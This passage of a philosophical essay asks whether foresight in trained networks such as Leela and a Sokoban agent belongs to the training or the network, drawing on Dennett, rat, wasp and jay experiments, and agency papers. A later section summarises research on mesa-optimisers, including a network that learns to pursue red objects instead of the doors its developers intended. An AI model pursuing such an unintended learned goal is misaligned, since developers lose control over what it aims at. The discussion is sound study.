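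Dretske is right that the two machines have different structuring causes. The first machine is wired to follow routes because of its own pushes and the rewards they brought, while the second is wired that way because of an engineer with a printout. But it is hard to see why this should settle which of them has foresight, since they represent the same routes and use them in the same way. If the engineer's machine lacks foresight, then so would Ludwig's five-minute-old person, even though that person could be packing an umbrella because the sky looks dark.

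## Tests that separate the system's foresight from its training

We can look for foresight without knowing a system's history by changing what an action leads to, leaving the system as it is, and seeing whether its choice changes accordingly. Someone who packs an umbrella because the sky looks dark will probably leave it behind if a friend offers them a lift to the door, while someone who packs it out of habit will probably take it anyway. For a trained network, we keep the weights fixed so that further training can't produce the new choice.

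### A new rule for the counters game

Suppose players may now take up to 4 counters. A player who faces 5 must leave between 1 and 4, and the opponent then takes them all, so the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of 5. The right move from 18 is 3. The table machine still takes 2 because its entry for 18 hasn't changed, and the rule machine takes 2 because it still divides by 4. Both leave 16, and the opponent wins by taking 1. If we give the search machine the new rule, it plays out the new continuations and takes 3.

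The network trained on the original game receives only the number 18, so its input doesn't show that the rule has changed. It would take 2 even if it contained a perfect search, because that search would still use the old rule. A fair test needs a network that receives the limit as input and has trained on enough different limits to learn to use it. For example, it could be trained with limits of 2, 3 and 5 and then tested with a limit of 4.

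If this network takes 3, its choice depends on the new rule, so a list of moves for the old rule can't explain it. But the network may still not look ahead. With a limit of $m$, the winning move from $n$ counters is to take the remainder when $n$ is divided by $m+1$. A network that had learned this formula would choose correctly under every limit without representing any later position.

A more unusual rule would reveal whether the system relies on the formula. Suppose players may take 1, 3 or 4 counters, but not 2. Working up from the smallest piles, we find that the good numbers to leave are 0, 2, 7, 9, 14 and 16, so the only winning move from 18 is to take 4, leaving 14.

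| Counters a player may take | Winning move from 18 | Table or fixed rule | Remainder formula | Search with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 4 | 2 (now illegal) | 3 | 4 |

If a network trained only on ordinary limits took 4 here, it would probably be working out what each move leads to. With only three legal moves, one success could be luck, so researchers would need to try many piles. They would also have to choose the piles carefully, because with 1, 2 or 3 counters the winning move is the same under all the ordinary limits from 3 upwards, and a network using the old table would pass.

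This test is hard to run on the chess network Leela, because its input describes a board and has no place for a new rule. A language model can read the rule in its prompt. But changing only the game's wording isn't enough, because the same moves still win, as they did in the experiment that gave language models a disguised version of Nim.

### Rats that lose their taste for the reward

Psychologists have long used a similar test on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in another.

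Adams and Dickinson then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever. A control group got an aversion to the free food instead. Researchers usually produce such an aversion away from the lever, by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with something that makes it ill. Afterwards the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

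No food came during this test, so the rats could not learn by trial and error that pressing now led to a food they disliked. They had learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and they had to combine the two. If training had only linked the sight of the lever to pressing, both groups should have pressed equally often. The control group also rules out the possibility that rats press less after any illness. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

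The test differs slightly from testing a network with fixed weights, because the rats had to learn the aversion, which must have changed something in their brains. But they had no new experience of what pressing leads to.

The result also depends on how much training the rats have had. Adams later gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the food unpleasant. Only the 100-press group then pressed less. In the 500-press group, pressing had become more like a cached response. But when rats can choose between two levers that bring different foods, they stay sensitive to the value of the food even after long training.

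Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats responded to a change in the value of the food they earned in the middle of training, but not early or late in it. They trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and later gave the last group another 15 days. Before each test, they let the rats fill up on either the food they had earned or ordinary chow. The groups were small, but the result suggests that pressing may not depend on the outcome early in training as well as late in it. Something similar could happen in a network, so developers who save copies of the weights during training should test several of them, not just the last.

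### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

In the best-known story of an animal failing this kind of test, a digger wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She reportedly does this forty times in a row without pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's name, *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

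Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the Sphex anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But Fabre also described a second colony, where wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, tested a wasp of another species that did the same on the fifth attempt. The popular version leaves out these results.

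Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test in 1985. She used 31 wasps and moved each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps went back into the burrow every time, and ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in. Five gave up looking for it, and the other four didn't finish for other reasons.

Even the twelve persistent wasps may have had good reason to go back in. Some digger wasps use the burrow to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Parasites are also common around the nests, which might make another inspection worthwhile. Brockmann thought repeating the routine was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If so, going inside still serves the same purpose after the experimenter moves the cricket.

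To use this kind of test, we need to know what an action is for. The wasp herself need not know the reason for her visit, which may be a free-floating rationale. If we get the reason wrong, we may change a consequence that never mattered, see no change in her behavior, and conclude that she is mindless. We could make the same mistake with a network that keeps playing a move after a rule change, if the move also has an advantage that the new rule leaves intact.

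Some wasps do adjust when their usual method stops working. Keijzer describes one that was nesting on a steep slope and failed six times to grab her caterpillar in time after turning round. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle, held it in place with her legs while she turned, and then pulled it in. She may have imagined the solution or tried something else that happened to work.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

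Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested whether western scrub-jays, which store food as squirrels do, use what they have learned about the next morning when they store it. In the experiment, reported in *Behaviour of Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), the birds spent alternate mornings in two compartments for six days, always getting breakfast in one and never in the other. Then the researchers unexpectedly gave them food in the evening. The jays stored more of it in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

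In a second experiment, the compartments differed in the kind of food. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that the jays put peanuts where they expected kibble and kibble where they expected peanuts. The researchers concluded that the birds were planning for the next day, which would contradict the view that only humans act for needs they don't currently feel.

These results are more impressive than the squirrel's hoarding, because the jays' choices depended on what each bird had learned about two particular places. The evening food was also unexpected, so the birds hadn't been rewarded over a series of trials for storing food in the right compartment.

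However, jays might simply tend to store a food wherever they have found little of it before. This explanation, called the compensatory caching hypothesis, predicts the same result in both experiments but requires the jays only to remember past shortages, not to anticipate tomorrow's breakfast. Such a tendency would be like the remainder formula in the counters game, which adjusts to new facts without representing anything that happens later.

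Clayton and others later devised an experiment in which the two explanations predict different patterns, and tried it twice on Eurasian jays. The birds' behaviour fitted neither. In another experiment, scrub-jays stored a food they would want later rather than one they wanted at the time. But they did this on the second and third trials, when they might already have learned from the first. The jays are flexible, but it isn't clear that they represent the next morning.

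### What a system would have done

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind these tests to propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is whatever determines which action the system takes in each situation. For instance, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

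Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

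If it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If the cheese is instead usually on the left, so that $q$ is 0.1, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that $p$ falls to 0.25. A mouse that knows about these changes and adapts to them counts as an agent. If both changes happen at once, going right is best again, so a mouse that still goes right may have adapted or may just be repeating itself.

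Kenton and colleagues can also use such changes to distinguish means from ends. Suppose someone makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If it still adjusts, it must care about the position for its own sake.

### Adapting at run time or by retraining

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But if the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

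They say much the same about networks that learn by trial and error. Once the weights are fixed, most such networks wouldn't change their policy if their actions had different effects, but they would learn a different one if retrained in the changed environment. So the training process generally counts as an agent, while the finished network doesn't.

A system can adapt without foreseeing anything, so this does not by itself support crediting the foresight to the training. If the limit in the counters game rises to 4, retraining will eventually lead the network to take 3 from 18, but only after its moves under the new rule have led to losses or rewards. Natural selection also adapts by hindsight. By this standard, even the table machine is part of an agent, because the program that compiled its list would have compiled a different one for a different limit.

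Some finished networks are also exceptions. If a network can read the new limit and take 3 with its weights fixed, it has adapted by itself. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of the paper's authors suggests the name "proper agents" for systems whose agency is their own and not just inherited from evolution, design or training. The author gives the example of people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A spinal reflex, by contrast, would be different only if humans had evolved in a different world.

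Roman Leventov objects in the same discussion that people can change a policy after a single event, whereas the paper's account of repeated trials treats policies as fixed within each trial. His point also applies to language models, because one sentence in a prompt can change how a model acts for the rest of a conversation without changing its weights. We will miss this if we count only retraining as a change of policy.

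Another commenter doubts that there is always a right answer about what counts as a policy in a physical system. This is a serious problem for reflexes and ants, but less so for a network with fixed weights, because researchers can at least check that training contributed nothing new during the test.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a different approach, which doesn't require changing anything. They observe a system's behaviour and compare two ways of predicting it. One treats the system as a device that responds to its input in a fixed way, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal. If both start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

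$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions taken together, and $M_d$ is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predict the triangle's next step from its last step and what is in front of it. In the agent descriptions, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The method still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but classed it as a device when it ran in circles or turned at every wall.

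This works well for deciding which description is more useful, the purpose of Dennett's intentional stance. But it can't distinguish the table machine from the search machine, since they make the same moves. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result. AlphaGo's move-proposing network plays well even without the search program, and they think we can reasonably describe it as wanting to win, although it only reacts to the board. Kenton and colleagues object that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake accidental success for purpose, as with the rock in the pipe.

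Even if we knew how a system would respond to every possible input, we might not know what it wants or believes. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. There are usually several. For example, if a network takes 2 when the limit is 4, we could say it plays perfectly but believes the limit is still 3. To find out whether it looks ahead under the old rule or retrieves a stored move, we have to look inside.

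### New paths to old goals

In the rat experiment, Adams and Dickinson changed how much the food was worth without changing what the lever did. Similarly, we can change who wins the counters game without changing the legal moves. Suppose players may still take up to 3 counters, but whoever takes the last one loses. A player who faces 1 counter must take it and lose, so the numbers to leave the opponent are now 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and the right move from 18 is to take 1.

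A search machine with a built-in aim of taking the last counter would still take 2, even though that aim is no longer worth achieving. It looks ahead well, and would handle a new limit correctly, because it works out the consequences of its moves each time.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to find out what a system intends, which is to guarantee an outcome and check whether the system still acts the same way. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if something else were going to destroy the car. So he intends to get the money, but not to destroy the car.

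Ward and colleagues apply this to networks that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During one network's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin in front of this network's character, the character ignored it and carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the network didn't intend to get the coin. A network trained with coins in many places collected the coin when it was put in front of the character, and no longer went to the end of the level.

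The first network could still deal with enemies and obstacles in new levels. It adapted its route but kept the destination it had learned in training. This doesn't show that it planned its route, since it may only have reacted to each obstacle as it appeared. But a network could combine real look-ahead with a fixed goal. For instance, the Sokoban network works out a new route when researchers change its activity, but its input can't represent the information that pushing boxes onto targets is now a bad idea.

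Having a fixed goal doesn't rule out foresight in the minimal sense, which doesn't require such a network to reconsider whether its goal is good. A person who carefully plans a burglary has foresight even if nothing could persuade them that burglary is wrong. But training explains where the network's goal came from much better than it explains where the route came from.

### Changing a language model's situation in a sentence

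People can give a language model both the rules and the goal at run time. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, now an old model, to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user mentioned a banana, and kept trying if the user said "apple". In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, so it pursued a means to a goal it had only just received.

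Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They infer that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. The change in advice fits that reading, but GPT-4 could also have learned from its training text which advice usually goes with each situation.

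Another of their examples shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user how to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know. It seems much more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

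Adding a sentence to a prompt rarely changes just one thing. Adams and Dickinson dealt with a similar problem by giving the control group an aversion to the free food. Someone testing a language model could likewise add a sentence that draws as much attention to the explosive but doesn't say that the user knows how to make it. If the model also refuses that prompt, its refusal doesn't depend on the user already having the knowledge.

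### What a right or wrong answer leaves open

A network may pass because its training included this sort of change. If the training covered every limit from 2 to 10, the network could have a stored move for each combination of pile and limit, and it would take 3 from 18 without computing consequences. The test is therefore more convincing when the change is unlike anything in the training. This is hard to ensure for language models, whose training text describes a huge number of games and variants.

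If the rule never came up in training, nothing in training worked out the move. Someone who credits the training could still reply that it gave the network its ability to adapt. This returns us to the question of whether the maker of an ability also deserves credit for what the system does with it.

A failure may be just as hard to interpret. A strong chess player would probably blunder at first if knights moved three squares in a straight line, but we wouldn't conclude that she had never looked ahead with ordinary knights. Leela would have more trouble adapting, because some of its attention heads mostly connect squares that a knight can normally move between, and with fixed weights it couldn't easily form new ones. So its look-ahead may be real but work only under the normal rules of chess.

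A network may also find the right answer and not act on it, as Sandmann and colleagues observed in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Researchers should therefore combine a rule change with probes and interventions. For example, the network might take 2 counters when the new limit is 4. If its activity represents the opponent's possible replies as 1, 2 or 3 counters, and altering that information changes the move, the network is looking ahead with an outdated rule, which is still foresight, though mistaken. If researchers find no such information, or altering it doesn't change the move, the move looks more like a cached response.

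## The case for crediting both: a selecting process inside a selected system

A network that plays a pile of 18 counters by an outdated rule got the rule from its training, but it works out for itself what the rule implies for that pile. This suggests a way to credit both training and the network. Training selects whatever works, and it may produce a network that contains a second, faster selection process, which can reject a bad move without playing it.

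Dennett described this arrangement in animals in his 1970s essay *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978).

### An inner something that selects

The law of effect is the principle that animals repeat actions that bring them rewards. Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner hoped to explain all learning with it. Dennett thinks they failed but were right to value the principle, because it explains intelligent behaviour without assuming any intelligence at the start. An explanation that puts a clever little person inside the animal's head leaves that person's intelligence unexplained. The law of effect needs only varied responses and something that makes the useful ones more likely to recur.

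Dennett starts with animals that can't change their behaviour after birth. Suppose mutations make some of it changeable. This helps only if an animal keeps the useful changes, so selection favours animals with suitable reinforcers. A reinforcer is an inner event that makes the behaviour just before it more likely to be repeated. Eating normally sets one off. Animals whose reinforcers are set off by the wrong things die out. Dennett calls the survivors Skinnerian creatures.

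A Skinnerian creature has to perform an action to find out whether it works, which is slow and sometimes fatal. Dennett therefore applies the same argument to animals that also have an "inner environment", a region of the brain that responds to possible actions before the animal performs them and makes some of them more likely. In many of these animals the region would be useless or harmful, but in a few it would happen to favour actions that also succeed in the world. This, in a phrase Dennett borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", so those animals would learn faster and more safely.

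Dennett writes that the inner environment is "just an inner something that selects". The outer environment still determines what succeeds in the end, but a part of the animal now does some of the selecting in its place, just as some selection had earlier come to happen through pain instead of death.

A mechanism can sort possible actions only by their physical features, so inner selection helps only if candidates that share a feature normally have the same effect on behaviour. In the Sokoban network, the marks on a route normally lead the player or a box along that route. If the same marks sometimes led to random wandering, the network couldn't improve its play by favouring some marks over others. Dennett thinks that when this condition holds, we can say that the candidates have a meaning and that the animal is choosing among plans or hypotheses. If he is right, a system can represent reasons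 even if the process that produced it represents nothing.

Dennett also makes a much stronger claim, that all genuine learning and invention involve generating candidates and testing them. He asks where the information in a new design comes from. If it all comes from outside, somebody else has redesigned the system. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the real design work happened earlier. The only other possibility he sees is that the system receives something its old design didn't determine, and accepts or rejects it by standards it already has.

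Gradient descent fits this description only loosely, since it calculates an improvement instead of trying out variants. But the case for crediting both requires only that training keeps what lowers the loss or raises the reward, and that the resulting network in turn sorts possible moves by their consequences. It doesn't depend on Dennett's stronger claim.

### Selectors that stand in for the world

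The psychologist Donald Campbell published a similar theory in 1974. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, summarises it in three ideas. First, trials at the lowest level are blind, meaning that the process that produces them cannot foresee the results. The environment eliminates the bad ones, and the good ones remain. Second, what remains can act as a "vicarious selector", which rejects new trials before the environment does. Third, these selectors form a nested hierarchy, because a selector can itself vary and undergo selection.

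Suppose some of the leaves in a forest are poisonous and taste bitter. The poison kills animals that swallow them, but an animal that dislikes bitter tastes spits them out. If it remembers what the bitter leaves looked like, it doesn't have to taste them again. If it can also picture where they grow, it may not make the trip. Each of these tests is quicker and safer than the one before, but it works only as long as the leaves it rejects are the poisonous ones.

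Campbell's theory offers an alternative to William Paley's argument that if an animal doesn't look ahead, some other mind must do so for it. An animal that pictures where the bitter leaves grow does look ahead, even though the process at the bottom of the hierarchy is blind. A network could likewise have foresight that its training lacked.

Like Dennett, Campbell claimed that a process of blind variation and selective retention underlies all genuine increases in knowledge. Cziko admits in *Without Miracles* that this may sound true by definition, but he thinks it can be stated in ways that evidence could refute. The case for crediting both doesn't depend on whether he is right, because we can ask whether a particular network contains a selector.

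### Four kinds of creature

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) arranged these ideas into a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". He named the creatures on its four floors after Charles Darwin, Skinner, Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

| Creature | What is generated | What tests it | Where the test's standards came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Organisms with different genes | Survival and reproduction | The surroundings, without anyone setting them |
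| Skinnerian | Actions the animal performs | Signals of reward or punishment | Reinforcers the animal was born with |
| Popperian | Actions the animal hasn't yet performed | An inner environment | Inheritance or the animal's own experience |
| Gregorian | Options that words and other tools help to form | An inner environment that also uses those tools | Other people, in addition to the sources above |

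A Popperian creature's inner environment has to contain information about the outer one, or it would select actions no better than random ones, but it doesn't have to be a replica. Pilots can learn which moves end in a crash from a flight simulator, but they can also learn a good deal from a book. Similarly, a person can think about touching a hot stove without having a replica of the stove or the burn in their head.

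Some inner tests are crude. Babies who have just learned to crawl refuse to cross a sheet of glass over a drop, even if they have never fallen. A rat that has vomited after eating a new food avoids anything that looks and smells like it. In both cases, Dennett says, the body reacts badly to the prospect of the action, though the baby inherited its reaction and the rat learned it.

Gregorian creatures also use what others have worked out. Gregory's example is a pair of scissors, which is a product of intelligence and also gives intelligence to its user. Words are the most important such tools because people can use them to improve both their ideas and how they test them.

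During training, the Sokoban network resembles a Skinnerian creature because it makes pushes and the resulting rewards change its weights. After training, its weights are fixed, but it can still drop a route before the player takes a step, as a Popperian creature would. A language model may also have Gregorian standards, since it learned what counts as a good rhyme from text that people wrote.

However, the order of the floors is open to question. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) adds "Humean creatures", named after David Hume, which learn by classical conditioning that one event predicts another. In a survey of invertebrates he uses, the animals known to learn by trial and error are a subset of those that can learn predictions. If the survey is complete, which he doubts, prediction may have come first.

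A language model trained on recorded text is more like a Humean creature. Yet Qwen-3 14B uses the upcoming word "accountant" to choose "an". If this is a simple form of inner selection, the model reached it without first learning from the results of its own actions. In a later reply, Dennett (2018) describes the floors as plateaus in a gradual process, and he never claimed that they were distinct periods in evolution.

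### When training builds a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the machine-learning version of this view in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some criterion it represents internally. The designer of a bottle cap was an optimiser, having searched for something that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't one because it does no searching. Similarly, gradient descent is an optimiser that searches for good weights, and the network it produces may also be one, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

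They use a toy model to explain when this is likely to happen. Suppose a network will face $N$ different situations, each of which requires a completely different strategy. They measure the work of finding a good strategy in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Training can do $P$ bits of work altogether. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a search that does $x$ bits of work whenever the network runs, and use the rest to prepare responses in advance. The total for each situation is

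$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The work done in advance has to be divided among all the situations, but the network can apply its whole search to the one it is in. The table illustrates this with invented values, $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$.

| Situations | Best size of search | Bits prepared in training, per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
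| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search is hardly worth building. With a thousand, it does all the work.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own strategy. In the counters game there is no limit to the number of piles, but one remainder rule covers them all, so variety alone would not lead training to produce a search. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough for perfect play.

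They also discuss features of training that could affect whether a network learns to search. A preference for simple networks favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter to describe than every turn in one long maze. A penalty on computing time discourages it, because using answers prepared in advance is quicker. Memory helps a network search by letting it reuse intermediate results. Training on human behaviour may also help, since predicting people who plan may require something like planning.

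When the paper appeared, researchers could hardly check any of this inside a network. The Sokoban network now looks like a fairly good example. It faces many different puzzles and has the kind of memory that helps with search. It is uncertain whether it meets the strict definition, because nobody has found the criterion by which it rejects a route. Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that a network that played chess well without a search program would have to learn something like a tree search. Leela plays well without one and looks ahead, but the experiments on it don't show a move-by-move search through the game.

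### What training supplies and what the network supplies

The view that credits both can now be stated more exactly. Training supplies two things:

1. The general reason for having look-ahead, which is that over many positions it led to a lower loss or a higher reward.
2. The standard by which the network judges outcomes, such as whether the boxes end up on the targets.

The network makes the particular forecast at run time. In a new Sokoban puzzle, for example, it may represent that a box will reach its target if the player pushes it up and then right. The network never trained on this puzzle, so nothing in the training process could have represented that route.

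The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides make much the same distinction in biology. They write that natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" (quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*). They therefore regard animals as carrying out adaptations that worked in the past, rather than trying to have as many descendants as possible. Our taste for fat and sugar suited people who were short of calories, and it doesn't shift to low-calorie food when we eat too much.

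An adaptation can also be an ability to work things out. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates this with a slice of Swiss cheese in the fridge. Evolution provided the hunger, but the person figured out that opening the fridge would satisfy it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same two levels in markets, where bankruptcy is a slow test that eventually corrects a firm's faster but less reliable methods of planning. Bankruptcy may explain why the surviving firms have careful managers, but a manager still has to work out how much flour to order for next week.

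The standard the network uses may differ from the one its training applied. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in its training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same rewards. If the doors are later blue and something else is red, the network may plan a good route to the red object instead of the door. Training still produced the network's standard, but the developers intended a different one.

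The two reasons also differ in whether the network represents them. In *Learning and Labeling*, Dennett (1993) describes a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The rationale is obvious to us, "but it is nothing to the cuckoo". Likewise, the Sokoban network probably does not represent why training gave it a planning mechanism, but it does represent the route, which is its reason for the next push.

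Dennett uses Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge *in* a system and knowledge *to* the system. Knowledge to a system is knowledge it can separate from its original use and apply elsewhere. A polar bear deals expertly with snow but can't consider snow in general. By this standard, Leela's representation of a later rook move may not be knowledge to Leela, because the experiments show only that it affects which move Leela chooses. The forecast is Leela's in the modest sense that Leela computes it and acts on it.

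### Does this count one achievement twice?

A network's weights and the position it is given together determine what it computes. Some systems then pick a move at random according to the computed probabilities, but that adds no foresight. One could therefore argue that the forecast was already in the weights when training ended, and that crediting the network as well would count the training's achievement twice.

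Dennett traces a new design to an earlier process whenever an old design already guaranteed it. This seems to support the objection, but he treats input as a separate contribution. A machine's next step may follow strictly from its program and its input, even though the program doesn't settle which input arrives. The Sokoban weights don't determine a route until there is a puzzle. Similarly, a teacher can explain long multiplication, a method that fixes the answer to every such problem, without having worked out 4,817 times 362.

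The contributions can also change and fail separately. Retraining the network with different rewards may change the standard it uses to evaluate outcomes, while giving it another puzzle with its weights unchanged changes only its forecast. The network that heads for red objects can predict its route perfectly while using the wrong standard. Another network may use the right standard but predict incorrectly where a box will end up.

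Part of the objection still holds, though. In Sokoban, training produced a network that could represent the later pushes in a new puzzle and choose accordingly, but the training process didn't do this itself. So the only foresight here is the network's, although training deserves credit for it as a coach deserves credit for a pupil's.

Leela is different because a search program looked ahead in the positions Leela trained on. We can credit the search program with foreseeing how those positions might continue, and Leela with foreseeing how new ones might.

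### Forecasts that rely on stored answers

Look-ahead and cached responses often occur together, so the division often looks less clear than it does when a network works out everything at run time. A baby at the edge of the glass may be responding to the prospect of a fall, but its aversion to the drop is inherited.

A fifth machine for the counters game shows the difficulty. With 18 counters left, it tries each of its three moves and each of the opponent's three replies, then looks up the nine resulting positions in a table that lists whether the player to move can win. If it takes 1, the opponent can leave it with 16, which the table lists as a loss. If it takes 3, the opponent can leave it with 12, also listed as a loss. If it takes 2, the opponent can leave only 15, 14 or 13, from all of which the machine can win, so it takes 2.

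The machine looked two moves ahead, and whatever compiled the table had already accounted for the rest of the game. We can check this by changing the entry for 16 from a loss to a win, which makes taking 1 look as good as taking 2, or by stopping the machine from trying out replies. So the division still applies to parts of the computation, but it doesn't give either side a percentage of the credit for the move.

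Suppose a network has both a stored answer for 18 and a working search, and either is enough to produce the move. If researchers disable one, the network still takes 2 by using the other. When both are intact, there may be no good answer to which one produced the move.

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network has foresight, but the move it plays doesn't result from that foresight. We therefore have to assign credit for each choice separately. A network that looks ahead in one position may rely on a cached response in the next, especially if that position came up in training.

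### Whether anyone owns the reason

Dennett might accept this division and still deny that it tells us who owns the reason, because he thinks there are no deeper facts about what a design is for. In the *Brainstorms* essay he asks whether Einstein created his great insights while thinking, or whether his genes and upbringing had already guaranteed them. Dennett says we can't tell just by inspecting a stroke of genius, and he hopes it is clear "how little hinges on knowing the answer to this question."

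When the work took place matters more for a trained network, because it affects how the network will perform if the rules change. Researchers can investigate the timing as a factual question, even if whose foresight it is isn't one.

We can divide the credit between training and the trained network by describing what each process contributed, without a further fact about which one owns the foresight. Someone who agrees with Dennett can accept that as a complete answer. Searle would still want to know whether the internal states of the Sokoban network are really about boxes, which the division doesn't settle.

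Despite his doubts, Dennett still gives people credit. The mathematician Henri Poincaré once lay awake after drinking black coffee and felt ideas collide until some of them locked together. He concluded that an unconscious part of him had produced the combinations, and he was unhappy that this part had to be either wiser than he was or an automaton that blindly tried everything. Dennett replies that if we explain intelligence properly, none of its smallest parts will be intelligent, so the genius was Poincaré himself rather than one of his parts.

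The same reply applies to anyone who looks for the one attention head or unit in a network that has the foresight. It also raises the question of how much the whole should include, since one could count the training program along with the network. For a forecast about a new puzzle, a good reason to leave the training program out is that it has stopped running by the time the puzzle arrives, and the network still finds the route.
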